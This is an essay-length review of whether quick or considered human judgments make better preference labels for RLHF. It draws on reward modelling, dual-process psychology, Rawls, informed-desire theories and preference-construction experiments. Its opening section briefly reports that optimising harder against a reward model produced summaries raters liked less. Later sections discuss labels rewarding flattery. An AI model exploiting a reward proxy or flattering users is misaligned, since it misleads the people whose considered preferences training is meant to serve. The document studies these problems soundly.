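# Fast and deliberate human judgment as sources of preference signals for AI

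## Preference labels and the two kinds of thinking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards outputs that people judge to be better. Usually, a person called a rater compares two answers from the model and picks one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Developers of chat assistants rely on these labels because nobody has managed to write a formula for a helpful or tactful answer.

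Raters often choose on a first reading, with no extra time or information and no request for reasons. A label given this way is a quick label. A considered judgment is one that a person reaches after adequate time, information and reflection, and would stand by afterwards. The model learns from the label, so it matters a good deal whether the quick label matches the rater's considered judgment. Researchers in philosophy, psychology, economics and machine learning have studied this question, and much of their work relies on psychologists' distinction between automatic and effortful thinking.

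### From a choice to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the method to teach simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games, without showing the learner the score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI applied it to text, to train a model to write good short summaries of Reddit posts. Their procedure is a plain example of how labels shape a model's behaviour.

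A rater reads two summaries of the same post, at least one of them usually written by some version of the model, and picks the better one. After many thousands of picks, the researchers train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a post and a summary and outputs a single number, the reward. They train it to give the higher number to the summary the rater picked. They then adjust the model that writes the summaries by reinforcement learning so that its summaries get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. In this last stage the reward model takes the raters' place, but only up to a point. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised lightly against the reward model, raters liked the results better, but when they optimised much harder, raters liked the results less, and eventually their preferences ran opposite to the reward.

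The link between picks and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with chess Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. A reward gap of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Training adjusts the rewards until the predicted chances fit the raters' picks. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the chance the reward model gave to the rater's pick. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, so picks with a lower predicted chance change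 the rewards more.

The formula and its penalty use only a prompt, two answers and the winner. A rater who glanced at both answers for four seconds and a rater who spent an hour with reference books contribute the same term if they picked the same answer. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick A, so the reward gap settles near 1. All 100 may lean slightly towards A and waver, or 73 may firmly want A and 27 firmly want B. Alternatively, 46 might have spotted a mistake in B while the other 54 cannot tell and guess, half of them picking A. The reward gap is the same in each case, though a developer who knew the difference would want to respond to each one differently.

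Developers collect a little more than the choice itself. Raters for Stiennon and colleagues marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale of preference. But the loss that trained Stiennon and colleagues' reward model used only which summary won, and Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, that Anthropic also reduced its scale to a binary signal. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed the same 10% chance of a random answer for every rater, hasty or careful.

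Some of what the label leaves out can be recovered. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, asked language models to predict how individual raters would judge new pairs. Of the extra data about each rater, spoken explanations of earlier choices helped most, while logs of mouse movements and clicks often made the predictions worse.

Developers now get preference labels from AI models as well as from people. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels used for the latest models.

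### How long raters take

Standard preference datasets do not log response times, as *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out, so published response times come from scattered studies that measured them differently. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, does log them, but *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that its timer also ran while raters filled in further ratings and wrote justifications.

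The early figures are mainly of historical interest. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues watched two clips of one or two seconds each and answered the average query in three to five seconds. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set took thousands of rater hours. Two thousand hours would average 111 seconds for each of the 64,832 comparisons in their dataset. This is a rough estimate at best, because "thousands" may mean more than two thousand, and raters also spent time writing down their interpretation of each summary before they saw the original post.

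A better measurement for chat answers now comes from He and colleagues, who timed professional raters over 4,200 judgments. The raters took a median of 47 seconds to choose the more helpful answer and 48 seconds to judge harmlessness. In the music comparisons of *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), raters listened to each clip for a median of 13.5 seconds and heard two clips per vote. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, by Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), people judging paintings took 10.7 seconds per item by comparison and 27.3 seconds by direct rating, though only five people took part. Raters in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took much longer, needing 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to deliberately hard queries.

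Most of this spread comes from the material. Seven minutes on two long technical answers may be hastier than five seconds on two short clips, so time relative to the amount of reading is a more useful measure. Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies found that adults read English silently at about 240 words a minute. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sampled pairs from the same Anthropic dataset that He and colleagues used, and the sampled pairs averaged 356 words including the prompt. Reading every word would take about 90 seconds, nearly twice the median that He and colleagues measured. This suggests that annotators skimmed, although the two samples differ, and He and colleagues cut idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, which may have removed some quiet reading.

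De Langis and colleagues observed skimming directly by blurring the text on screen, so that 300 participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, and recording what each person uncovered. Participants often decided before they had finished reading. The words they skipped were mostly towards the end of an answer, and they skipped more words in the answer they rejected (22 on average) than in the one they chose (16). This is an unnatural way to read, and some participants complained that it slowed them down. Skipping was not associated with more disagreement between raters, which suggests that raters can often recognize a poor answer early. But a rater who stops halfway through a fluent answer cannot see an error in its last paragraph, and the label will not show that the rater stopped early.

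### Type 1 and Type 2 processing

Psychologists have names for the contrast between a first reaction and later deliberation. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, define Type 1 processing as thinking that runs automatically once triggered and doesn't need working memory, the small store that holds what people are currently thinking about. Type 2 processing needs working memory and therefore takes effort. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* popularized the two as System 1 and System 2. A rater uses Type 1 to sense at once that an answer is rude and Type 2 to work through its arithmetic line by line. Joshua Greene extended the distinction to moral dilemmas, contrasting emotional reactions with the weighing of consequences.

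Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002) described one way Type 1 processing goes wrong, which they called attribute substitution. A person faced with a hard question often answers an easier one that comes to mind sooner, without noticing the swap. A rater asked which of two answers about kidney disease is more accurate may in effect judge which one sounds more confident, or which is longer. This is worse for training than carelessness. Purely random picks shrink the gaps between rewards but don't change the order of the answers, and more labels will make that order clear. If most raters make the same substitution, their errors all favor the same kind of answer, and more labels only train the reward model to predict the substitute more precisely.

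In a common version of the theory, Type 1 supplies a first answer and Type 2 sometimes overrides it. A standard example is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the person has to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the right answer is five. Kahneman and Frederick reported that half of a group of Princeton students got it wrong, although any of them could have checked the sum in a few seconds. So an override requires the person to suspect that the first answer is wrong and to know a better procedure, as well as to have time.

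In *The Mythical Number Two*, David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018) object to sorting thought into two types. They argue that mental processes can be conscious, intentional, efficient or controllable, but that these properties do not consistently occur together. A practised typist, for example, intends to write a word but is not aware of choosing the keys. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied in the same year that the theory does not require the properties to line up. It defines Type 2 thinking by its use of working memory and Type 1 by running automatically, and speed only tends to accompany Type 1. That seems a fair reply, but it means that a label given in four seconds is not necessarily intuitive, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect Type 1 thinking from response times.

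The time a rater takes does not always show how carefully they deliberated. A rater may deliberate only briefly because the comparison is easy, a relationship that the drift-diffusion model of choice describes mathematically. A slow rater may be stuck or distracted. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

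In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared pairs of 500-word stories and made six judgments about each pair. Their median times per pair ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. The fastest was an English major and professional reader who kept a steady pace throughout, but who would look careless from timing alone, having either skimmed or read at well over twice the ordinary speed. Excluding this reader changed the overall results by less than two percentage points, while excluding some slower readers changed them by up to four.

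Wim De Neys disputes the idea that sound answers come mainly from correction. He and Bence Bago (2019) gave people the bat-and-ball puzzle under a tight deadline while they were remembering a pattern of dots, which left little capacity for Type 2 processing. The same people then answered again with no time limit. Across seven studies, many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it the first time. De Neys (2023) concludes that intuition can produce the correct answer alongside the tempting wrong one, and that deliberation begins when the two are close enough in strength to leave a person unsure.

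How far to trust a rater's intuition depends on how it developed. Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), who began with opposing views of expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust when the subject has stable regularities and the expert has had good feedback on past judgments. Raters for Stiennon and colleagues got some feedback of this kind during training, when they learned immediately, for some comparisons, which summary the researchers had picked and why. That would tune a rater's intuition to the researchers' idea of a good summary. A rater who compares medical answers but never hears which advice turned out well lacks the feedback needed to develop reliable intuition.

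### What separates a quick label from a considered judgment

Timing a rater cannot show which kind of thinking they used, so it is more useful to describe the gap between a quick label and a considered judgment by the conditions people can change. The ones that matter are how much time the rater has, what information they have, what question they are asked, and whether they must give reasons.

More time lets a rater finish the text and follow up a suspicion, but it does not supply facts that are missing from the page. A rater who doesn't know whether a drug dose in an answer is right needs to look it up in a reference work, which is quick, because thinking for longer won't help. The summary raters could check against the original post, but raters of open-ended chat answers often have no such document.

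The question can change the result even when the rater and the texts stay the same. In the story study, the seven readers compared 20 pairs of stories by the models DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. They chose R1 61% of the time when asked which story provoked more emotion, but 43% of the time when asked which they preferred overall. The 43% is compatible with an even split, but training a model on the emotion answers would still push it towards R1's style, which the overall answers did not support.

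Asking raters for reasons can add a lot of time. In a study by He and colleagues, raters watched a replay of each of their judgments and explained it aloud, which took about five times as long as the judgment itself. But when raters in the text-span study marked the passages they liked and disliked, the time per pair rose only from 419 seconds to 455, probably because they had already had to work out what they thought to answer the hard queries.

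Stated reasons may also be incomplete. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify raters' written justifications. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% anything close to flattery, although earlier research had found that both sway human judgments. The paper interpreted the low figures as a sign that its instructions to focus on substance had worked. The figures could equally be low because raters left out influences they had not noticed, and the justifications alone cannot show which explanation is right.

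In practice, several of these conditions tend to change together. The researchers on the summary project agreed on 73% of a sample of comparisons, but on about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion adds time, brings in details that a colleague noticed, makes people explain themselves and puts some pressure on them to agree. The figures don't show which of these raised the agreement rate, or whether the agreed answers were better.

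### Errors of fact and differences of value

Raters can disagree because one of them has a fact wrong or because they have different values, in a broad sense that includes taste. For example, a rater may prefer answer A because they believe a false statement in it. Or two raters may know everything relevant, but one wants a blunt answer and the other wants a gentle one. A rough test is to imagine that both raters have the same correct information. If they would then agree, their disagreement was about facts.

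Some projects collect ratings of accuracy separately from other judgments. When Stiennon and colleagues evaluated their models in more detail, raters scored each summary's accuracy and overall quality separately. Accuracy was scored on a seven-point scale, and a summary that stated anything not in the original post could score no higher than five. MultiPref likewise has raters judge truthfulness apart from helpfulness and harmlessness. But reward models usually learn from the overall choice, which already combines the rater's beliefs about what is true with their view of what matters.

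Low agreement does not show whether readers have different tastes or are choosing almost at random. In the story study, the readers' overall agreement was 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute this to real differences in taste, but their checks on pacing and confidence would not by themselves rule out near-random choices between stories of similar quality. The individual totals are better evidence. A reader who picked at random over 60 pairs would nearly always choose the reasoning-trained model's story between 37% and 63% of the time. One reader chose it 80% of the time, which chance does not plausibly explain, and another chose it 37% of the time.

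Many preference labels mix liking with factual belief. A rater may prefer an answer that recommends a vitamin supplement partly because its tone is encouraging and partly because they believe the supplement works. If the belief is false, better information gives a clear reason to revise that part of the judgment. The liking for encouragement is harder to assess. If the rater thinks it over for an evening, learns no new facts, and comes to prefer the blunter answer, that change alone doesn't show that the later preference should count for more.

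## Why considered judgments might deserve more authority

More time to think improves a rater's preference only if something useful happens during it, such as the rater learning a fact or noticing a conflict with another of their own views. Philosophers who give considered judgments more authority have therefore based their arguments on the conditions under which a person judges, what the person knows, and whether the person endorses the desire they end up with, rather than on time itself.

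### Rawls on the conditions of good judgment

John Rawls gave an early and unusually exact definition of considered judgments in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted principles to settle conflicts between people's interests, and he needed trustworthy judgments about particular cases to test those principles against.

In "Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics", John Rawls first describes a competent judge as someone who has normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, allows for their own biases and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. The judge's decision counts as a considered judgment if it meets seven conditions. The judge faces no penalty for the decision and gains nothing from it. The case is a real conflict, preferably of a familiar kind. The judge has looked carefully into the facts and heard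 all sides, and feels certain of the verdict. Other competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times. The judge also does not reach the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle.

Rawls included this last condition because a verdict deduced from a principle cannot test that principle. He calls such judgments intuitive, though they may follow a long inquiry, and he does not expect them to come with reasons. By this standard, a rater who checks the facts, weighs both answers and then picks one may have given a considered judgment even if they can't say why they picked it. A rater who mechanically applies the developer's guideline has not, because their choice only shows the developer what the guideline implies.

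Fear, self-interest and ignorance of the facts tend to make people judge unfairly. People who meet the conditions for considered judgment are largely free of all three, so their judgments are more likely to be right than judgments made without those safeguards. This argument seems sound, but it shows only that considered judgments are more reliable than others. A person can be calm, informed and disinterested and still be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* cites an extreme example from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in which someone judges that morality requires killing at random. The usual conditions do not rule out that judgment.

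In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls also discards judgments that people make hesitantly. Critics think this excludes useful judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with far-right commitments who feels only a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would remove the views most likely to correct the rest. A developer who discards low-confidence preference labels similarly risks losing labels that could correct the others.

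### Reflective equilibrium

In the 1971 book, Rawls also allows principles to correct judgments. A person looks for principles that would explain their considered judgments and, when the two conflict, revises whichever seems less credible. Suppose a rater believes that answers should always be frank, but prefers an answer that softens a bleak prognosis for a frightened patient. The rater could limit the rule to people who ask for the whole truth, or could decide that their preference was a mistake. Rawls called the state in which principles and judgments agree "reflective equilibrium".

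In the narrow version of reflective equilibrium, a person only smooths out irregularities in their existing views. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete this process.

A considered judgment might deserve more authority than a first reaction because it has had more chances to fail. If a person still holds a view after comparing it with their other beliefs and with strong opposing arguments, they have more reason to rely on it.

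Richard Brandt objected that the process may only make the person's starting views more consistent. Confidence in a judgment does not make it credible, and a set of prejudices can be consistent. Defenders answer that the wide version includes evidence about where judgments come from. For example, Peter Singer argues that people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge to save others because humans evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters. Someone who accepts this explanation can discount the reaction. That reply works for people who encounter the evidence and take it seriously, but the method can't guarantee that people will do either.

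Rawls also accepted that one person might reach different equilibria depending on where they began and how their reflection proceeded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise in the topic reduced the effect. A rater may therefore have no single considered judgment for a developer to collect.

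### What a fully informed person would want

Brandt's rival proposal, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), was that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, while nobody praises, rewards or pressures them. For example, someone who avoids all dogs because one bit them in childhood would go over the facts about dogs in this way. If the fear then faded, it would not count as rational.

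Peter Railton (1986) asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk would make him feel worse and that clear fluids would help. An informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids. Separating the two selves matters because someone who already knows how every detective story ends may not want to read one, but can still want their less informed self to enjoy it.

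Both proposals rely on the same reasoning. People want many things because of what they believe about them. If the beliefs are false or incomplete, the wants rest on a mistake that the person would wish to correct. So what a person would want with full information is a better guide to their good than what they want now.

David Velleman (1988) replied that the same facts can be presented vividly in more than one way. A table of survival rates, a film of the operation and a patient's diary may all be accurate and still lead the same person to want different things. Brandt's test works only if one of these presentations is the right one, and the facts alone do not determine which.

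David Sobel (1994) questioned whether anyone could have all the information. To rank the lives open to them, a person would need to know what living each one is like. Written reports may not convey that, and if the person lived the lives in turn, each would affect how they experienced the next. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't then experience Amish life as someone who has known nothing else does. Erasing the person's memory between lives would help, but they would eventually have to remember all the lives together to compare them, and Sobel doubted that this would produce one fair point of view.

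Connie Rosati (1995) argued that appreciating a particular kind of life requires certain character traits. A timid person might have to become bold to see what an adventurer values, and no one can have all such traits at once. Even if the timid person could change, they could reasonably ask why the preferences of someone so different should determine what is good for them.

These objections seriously weaken the idea of one fully informed standpoint, but they have much less force against the modest claim that a relevant fact usually improves a judgment. A rater can find out whether a drug dose is correct without having lived other kinds of life, such as that of the Amish. Relevant facts don't always help, because a selection of true facts can mislead. A rater who hears about the one error in answer A, but not the three in answer B, may end up further from the truth. The case for informing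 raters is therefore strong for errors of fact and weaker for differences of taste.

### Desires a person endorses

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to be moved by that craving. Frankfurt holds that this addict has sided with the wish to abstain, so if they take the drug, the craving moves them almost as an outside force would.

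Frankfurt was writing about free will, but others can extend his argument to what people value. A desire that a person wants to act on is more fully their own than one they disown. Respecting a person's values means giving more weight to what is their own, so endorsed desires should count for more. This fits preference labels well. Many people enjoy flattery but wish it did not sway them, and a quick label in favour of the flattering answer records only the enjoyment.

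Gary Watson (1975) asked why a desire about another desire should outrank it, when both are only desires. If the second desire needs the backing of a third, the series never ends. Frankfurt later answered that a person may stop when they find no conflict in themselves and expect none from further thought, much as someone may stop checking a sum once they have good reason to trust the result. That explains how the series can end. But a person can be wholehearted about a desire that came from advertising or a strict upbringing, so inner agreement doesn't show that the desire is good.

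### Huckleberry Finn

These arguments all favour some kind of reflection, but in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), Jonathan Bennett discusses a case in which reflection gives the worse answer. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up among slaveholders, and his conscience tells him that he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who never harmed Huck. He thinks this over and decides to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways ask who is on the raft, he cannot do it and tells them that the man aboard is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being weak.

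Bennett compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who wanted his men to overcome their horror at mass murder for the sake of a principle, and with the theologian Jonathan Edwards, who defended eternal torment with little sign of pity. He concludes that people should check their principles against their sympathies, but he does not think sympathy should always prevail. According to *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a critical reply, Bennett also holds that sympathy can conflict with good moralities, and that letting it override one's morality is irrational even when the result is welcome.

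Nomy Arpaly disputes that last point in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). On her reading, Huck's time with Jim has taught him to see Jim as a fellow human being, and he acts for that reason although he could not state it. His feelings respond to Jim's humanity, which his deliberation misses. If she is right, asking Huck to slow down and justify himself would have produced a worse judgment, because the only justifications he knew were those of a slaveholding society.

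Rawls could reply that Huck's resolve to turn Jim in was not a considered judgment, because Huck was applying a rule and was somewhat agitated. In wide reflective equilibrium, Huck would count his sympathy as evidence against the rule and would encounter arguments against slavery. The reply is fair, but people given extra time often reflect as Huck did, with the principles they already have, and ten more minutes will not give a rater an argument they have never heard.

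*Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* doesn't support trusting first reactions in general. In the last chapters, Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate plan to free Jim, which prolongs Jim's captivity for the sake of adventure. Jim would have been better off if Huck had thought harder about the plan.

### Whether error hides a true preference

Many economists assume that reflection reveals a preference the person already had. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them, a procedure called preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, for example, appeal to the decisions people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach assumes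 a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists. They argue that Type 2 (deliberate) processing cannot be that agent, because it seems to have evolved to support automatic thinking and may be unable to settle every choice on its own.

In an experiment with coffee mugs, students who had to choose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had been given a mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Being given a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as highly, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

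Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They give him the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, without changing his tastes. He now knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts do not make either option better overall, he breaks no rule of reasoning by choosing the more prominent one, so perfect reasoning has not given him a hidden preference for fruit.

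Infante and colleagues also re-examine how the statistician Leonard Savage dealt with an inconsistency in his own preferences. In one imaginary choice, he preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble that offered a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In another, he preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. This pair of preferences violates his own theory of rational choice. Savage rewrote the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, asked himself what he preferred in a third, simpler choice, and reversed his preference in the second. He felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this reasoning led to the only correct answer. He could have become consistent by changing his first preference instead.

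Daniel Hausman, a philosopher whose work Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden had criticized, answered that purification needs no inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he really prefers fruit. In their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they argue that Joe's regret depends on the setting too. In front of the mirror he attends to his waistline and regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he would have regretted bringing too little money to buy it. We need a reason beyond the regret itself to favor one of these judgments over the other.

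A defender could instead define purified preferences as the consistent set closest to the person's actual attitudes. This definition doesn't require the inner agent, but Savage's case shows that two different repairs may be equally close.

The criticism has limits, which Infante and colleagues acknowledge. If two suppliers sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive one has made a mistake, because price gives an independent standard. There is also an independent standard when a rater overlooks a false statement, but rarely when a rater chooses between tones.

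They also suggest a more modest use for preferences that have been made consistent. A doctor deciding for an unconscious patient can fit a consistent model to the patient's inconsistent past answers as a practical simplification, without believing that the patient actually held those consistent preferences. A reward model does something similar, since its scores rank answers consistently even when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

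### Preferences that people construct while answering

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic draws on decades of experiments to argue that people often have no existing ranking of complex or unfamiliar options. They construct a preference while they answer, and the form of the question partly shapes it.

His main evidence is the preference reversal. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers compared two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet is worth 9 chips on average:

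(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 9

The gamblers split about evenly when asked to choose between the safer bet and the long shot. When asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Of those who had just chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Slovic attributes this to the match between the question and the options. A price is a sum of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, often too little. People choosing between the options give more weight to the odds. When researchers replaced cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes and dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts.

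The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They added incentives and controlled for a long list of possible flaws, but the preference reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Practice may have revealed people's real preferences, or the penalties may only have taught people to give consistent answers.

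The effect also appears outside gambling. In a question about road safety, 67% of people chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, only 4% of their answers implied the same choice. People give extra weight to the feature they consider most important when they choose directly, so a reward model may learn different preferences from pairwise labels than from separate ratings, even when the raters take care over both.

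If preferences are constructed in this way, a slower answer may construct a new preference rather than recover a hidden one. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) observed careful thought doing this. They asked 28 students to rate job features, such as a short commute or a private office, before showing them any offers. The students then chose between two evenly matched jobs, after being told to weigh all the pros and cons as if the choice would shape their careers, and rated the features again. The new ratings favoured whichever job the student had picked. For example, those who chose the job with a cubicle now minded cubicles less. Earlier studies had found that most of this shift comes before the decision, so it isn't simply an excuse made up afterwards.

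A week later, the ratings of how desirable the features were had returned to about where they began. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes. The ratings of importance recovered less fully. For features that counted against the chosen job, they fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale that ran up to 8, and were still at 4.8 after a week. A weakness of the design is that the questions named the two employers only at the moment of decision, so some of the shift may come from the change in wording.

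Even so, the finding is a reason to be cautious about treating coherence as a sign of truth. The students' views were most coherent just after they had decided, partly because deciding had changed those views to fit together. A rater who deliberates for ten minutes may become more consistent and more confident in the same way, without learning anything about the answers.

Slovic does not conclude that every preference is equally good. He quotes advice that researchers should work as architects, "not as archaeologists", and build a defensible expression of what a person values. On this view, a considered judgment's authority depends on how the person built it, including what they knew and which alternatives they compared. The thesis that people construct their preferences is also weaker for familiar choices, since most raters already prefer, for example, not to be insulted.

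### Four tests of a more considered judgment

A developer who believes that a slower procedure yields more considered judgments can check by asking the same people again after a delay. If the slow answers reflect something lasting, they should change less than quick ones. In the job study, Simon and colleagues found the reverse for ratings of desirability. Ratings given a week later were closer to those from before the decision than to those given straight after careful thought. The test cannot distinguish a settled value from a lasting error such as a prejudice. It works best when raters have received no new information in between, since people who learn something new ought to change their answers.

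The developer can also test a judgment by swapping the order of the two answers, rephrasing the question, or asking for ratings instead of a choice. A more considered judgment should change less. A stable judgment is not necessarily a good one, since a rater who always favours the longer answer will do so however the question is asked. People also disagree about which changes should leave a judgment unaffected. Infante and colleagues borrow an argument from the economist Michael Bacharach that "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" are the same option only if the theorist decides to describe them that way. Similarly, "Which answer is more useful?" and "Which answer is better?" may be different questions, and a rater can sensibly answer them differently.

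The developer can also ask raters in advance what they want from an answer, and then check which labels fit. If a rater says they want to hear about their mistakes, a label favoring the answer that points one out fits that aim. This check can catch labels that reward flattery, since few people list flattery among their goals. But if the goals are wrong, the check will approve the wrong choices, as it would have if Huck had handed Jim over. People may also state the aims that sound best. In one experiment that Slovic describes, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer and yet put a higher price on the computer. He suggests that choosing brings nobler reasons to mind. Most people also have several aims, such as honesty and kindness, and rarely say how they would weigh one against another when they list them.

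Finally, the developer can wait until the person has lived with the result and ask whether they still endorse the judgment. Their answer can then reflect facts that more thought couldn't have supplied at the start, such as whether the advice worked. But the developer still has to decide which later moment should count, as Joe's regrets in front of the mirror and in the cafeteria show. The person's answer also depends partly on luck. A patient who chooses an operation with a 95% success rate may regret it if it fails, even though the choice was right given what was known at the time.

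## Experiments on personal choices made quickly or after thought

Psychologists and economists can apply checks like these in a laboratory when the choice is small enough. They have had people pick posters, taste jellybeans, buy petrol and choose between gambles, then looked at whether people stuck with their choices longer or made fewer mistakes after some thought. Thinking often removed mistakes that people could recognize. When people judged how much they liked a picture or a flavour, thinking did not visibly help and sometimes made their judgments worse.

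### Explaining a liking

In a 1993 study by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students looked at several posters and chose one to take home. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest just chose. The students who wrote down reasons were more likely to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting. When the researchers phoned a few weeks later, these students were less happy with their posters than the others were.

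Wilson and colleagues think that people who have to explain a preference give reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words. A student can easily say why a caption is funny but may struggle to say what is pleasing about a painted pond, so the caption counts for more once the student starts writing. On their account, the reasons fade within a few weeks and the earlier liking returns, but by then the student owns the humorous poster. Simon and colleagues found a similar pattern in their job study, where students' ratings of commutes and cubicles shifted as they decided and later drifted back. Jokes also go stale, so the students who wrote reasons may have been less happy simply because of the kind of poster they owned, though writing reasons still led them to choose it.

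A developer who asks raters to justify every label may run the same risk. Raters can easily cite headings, examples and length in an answer's favour, but tact is hard to describe. Asking for reasons could therefore bias the labels towards qualities that raters can name, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn the same bias.

In *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009) tested whether deliberation makes preferences less consistent. They had 32 students rate the attractiveness of a set of Chinese ideograms, then rate eight of them again about 50 minutes later. They told half the students to think hard and find clear reasons for each rating, and the other half to go with their first impression. Out of a possible 50 points, ratings changed by an average of 7.9 among the students who deliberated and 5.8 among those who went with their first impression.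 When 73 students rated paintings, the changes were 3.8 and 3.1 points, respectively. Half of the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, and the students who deliberated were no better at telling them apart.

In the third experiment, 60 students tasted jellybeans, and one group got no instructions about how to judge them. That group's ratings changed by 3.4 points, close to the 3.2 of the first-impression group and well below the 4.7 of the group told to think. Trying to think therefore seems to have made the ratings less consistent, while relying on gut feeling made little difference. In the last two experiments, the researchers varied how complex the information was and found that thinking reduced consistency more when it was complex. They attribute this to people attending to only a few features at once and weighing them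 differently each time. An earlier study by Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone supports this explanation, since people who had to think of reasons before rating each face were less consistent from one face to the next in how much weight they gave a feature such as the nose.

These effects are modest and come from small samples, and the first two only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The participants who deliberated also did so only briefly, spending 4.6 seconds on each ideogram compared with 2.4 seconds for the others. Both times are far shorter than the raters timed by He and colleagues spent on a pair of chat answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence about searching quickly for reasons than about long reflection.

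### Choosing while distracted

In 2006, Dijksterhuis, Nordgren and several colleagues gave students descriptions of four imaginary cars. Some students then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others spent the time solving anagrams. When each car had 12 features, the anagram group picked the best car more often. The researchers concluded that unconscious thought is better than conscious thought for complex choices.

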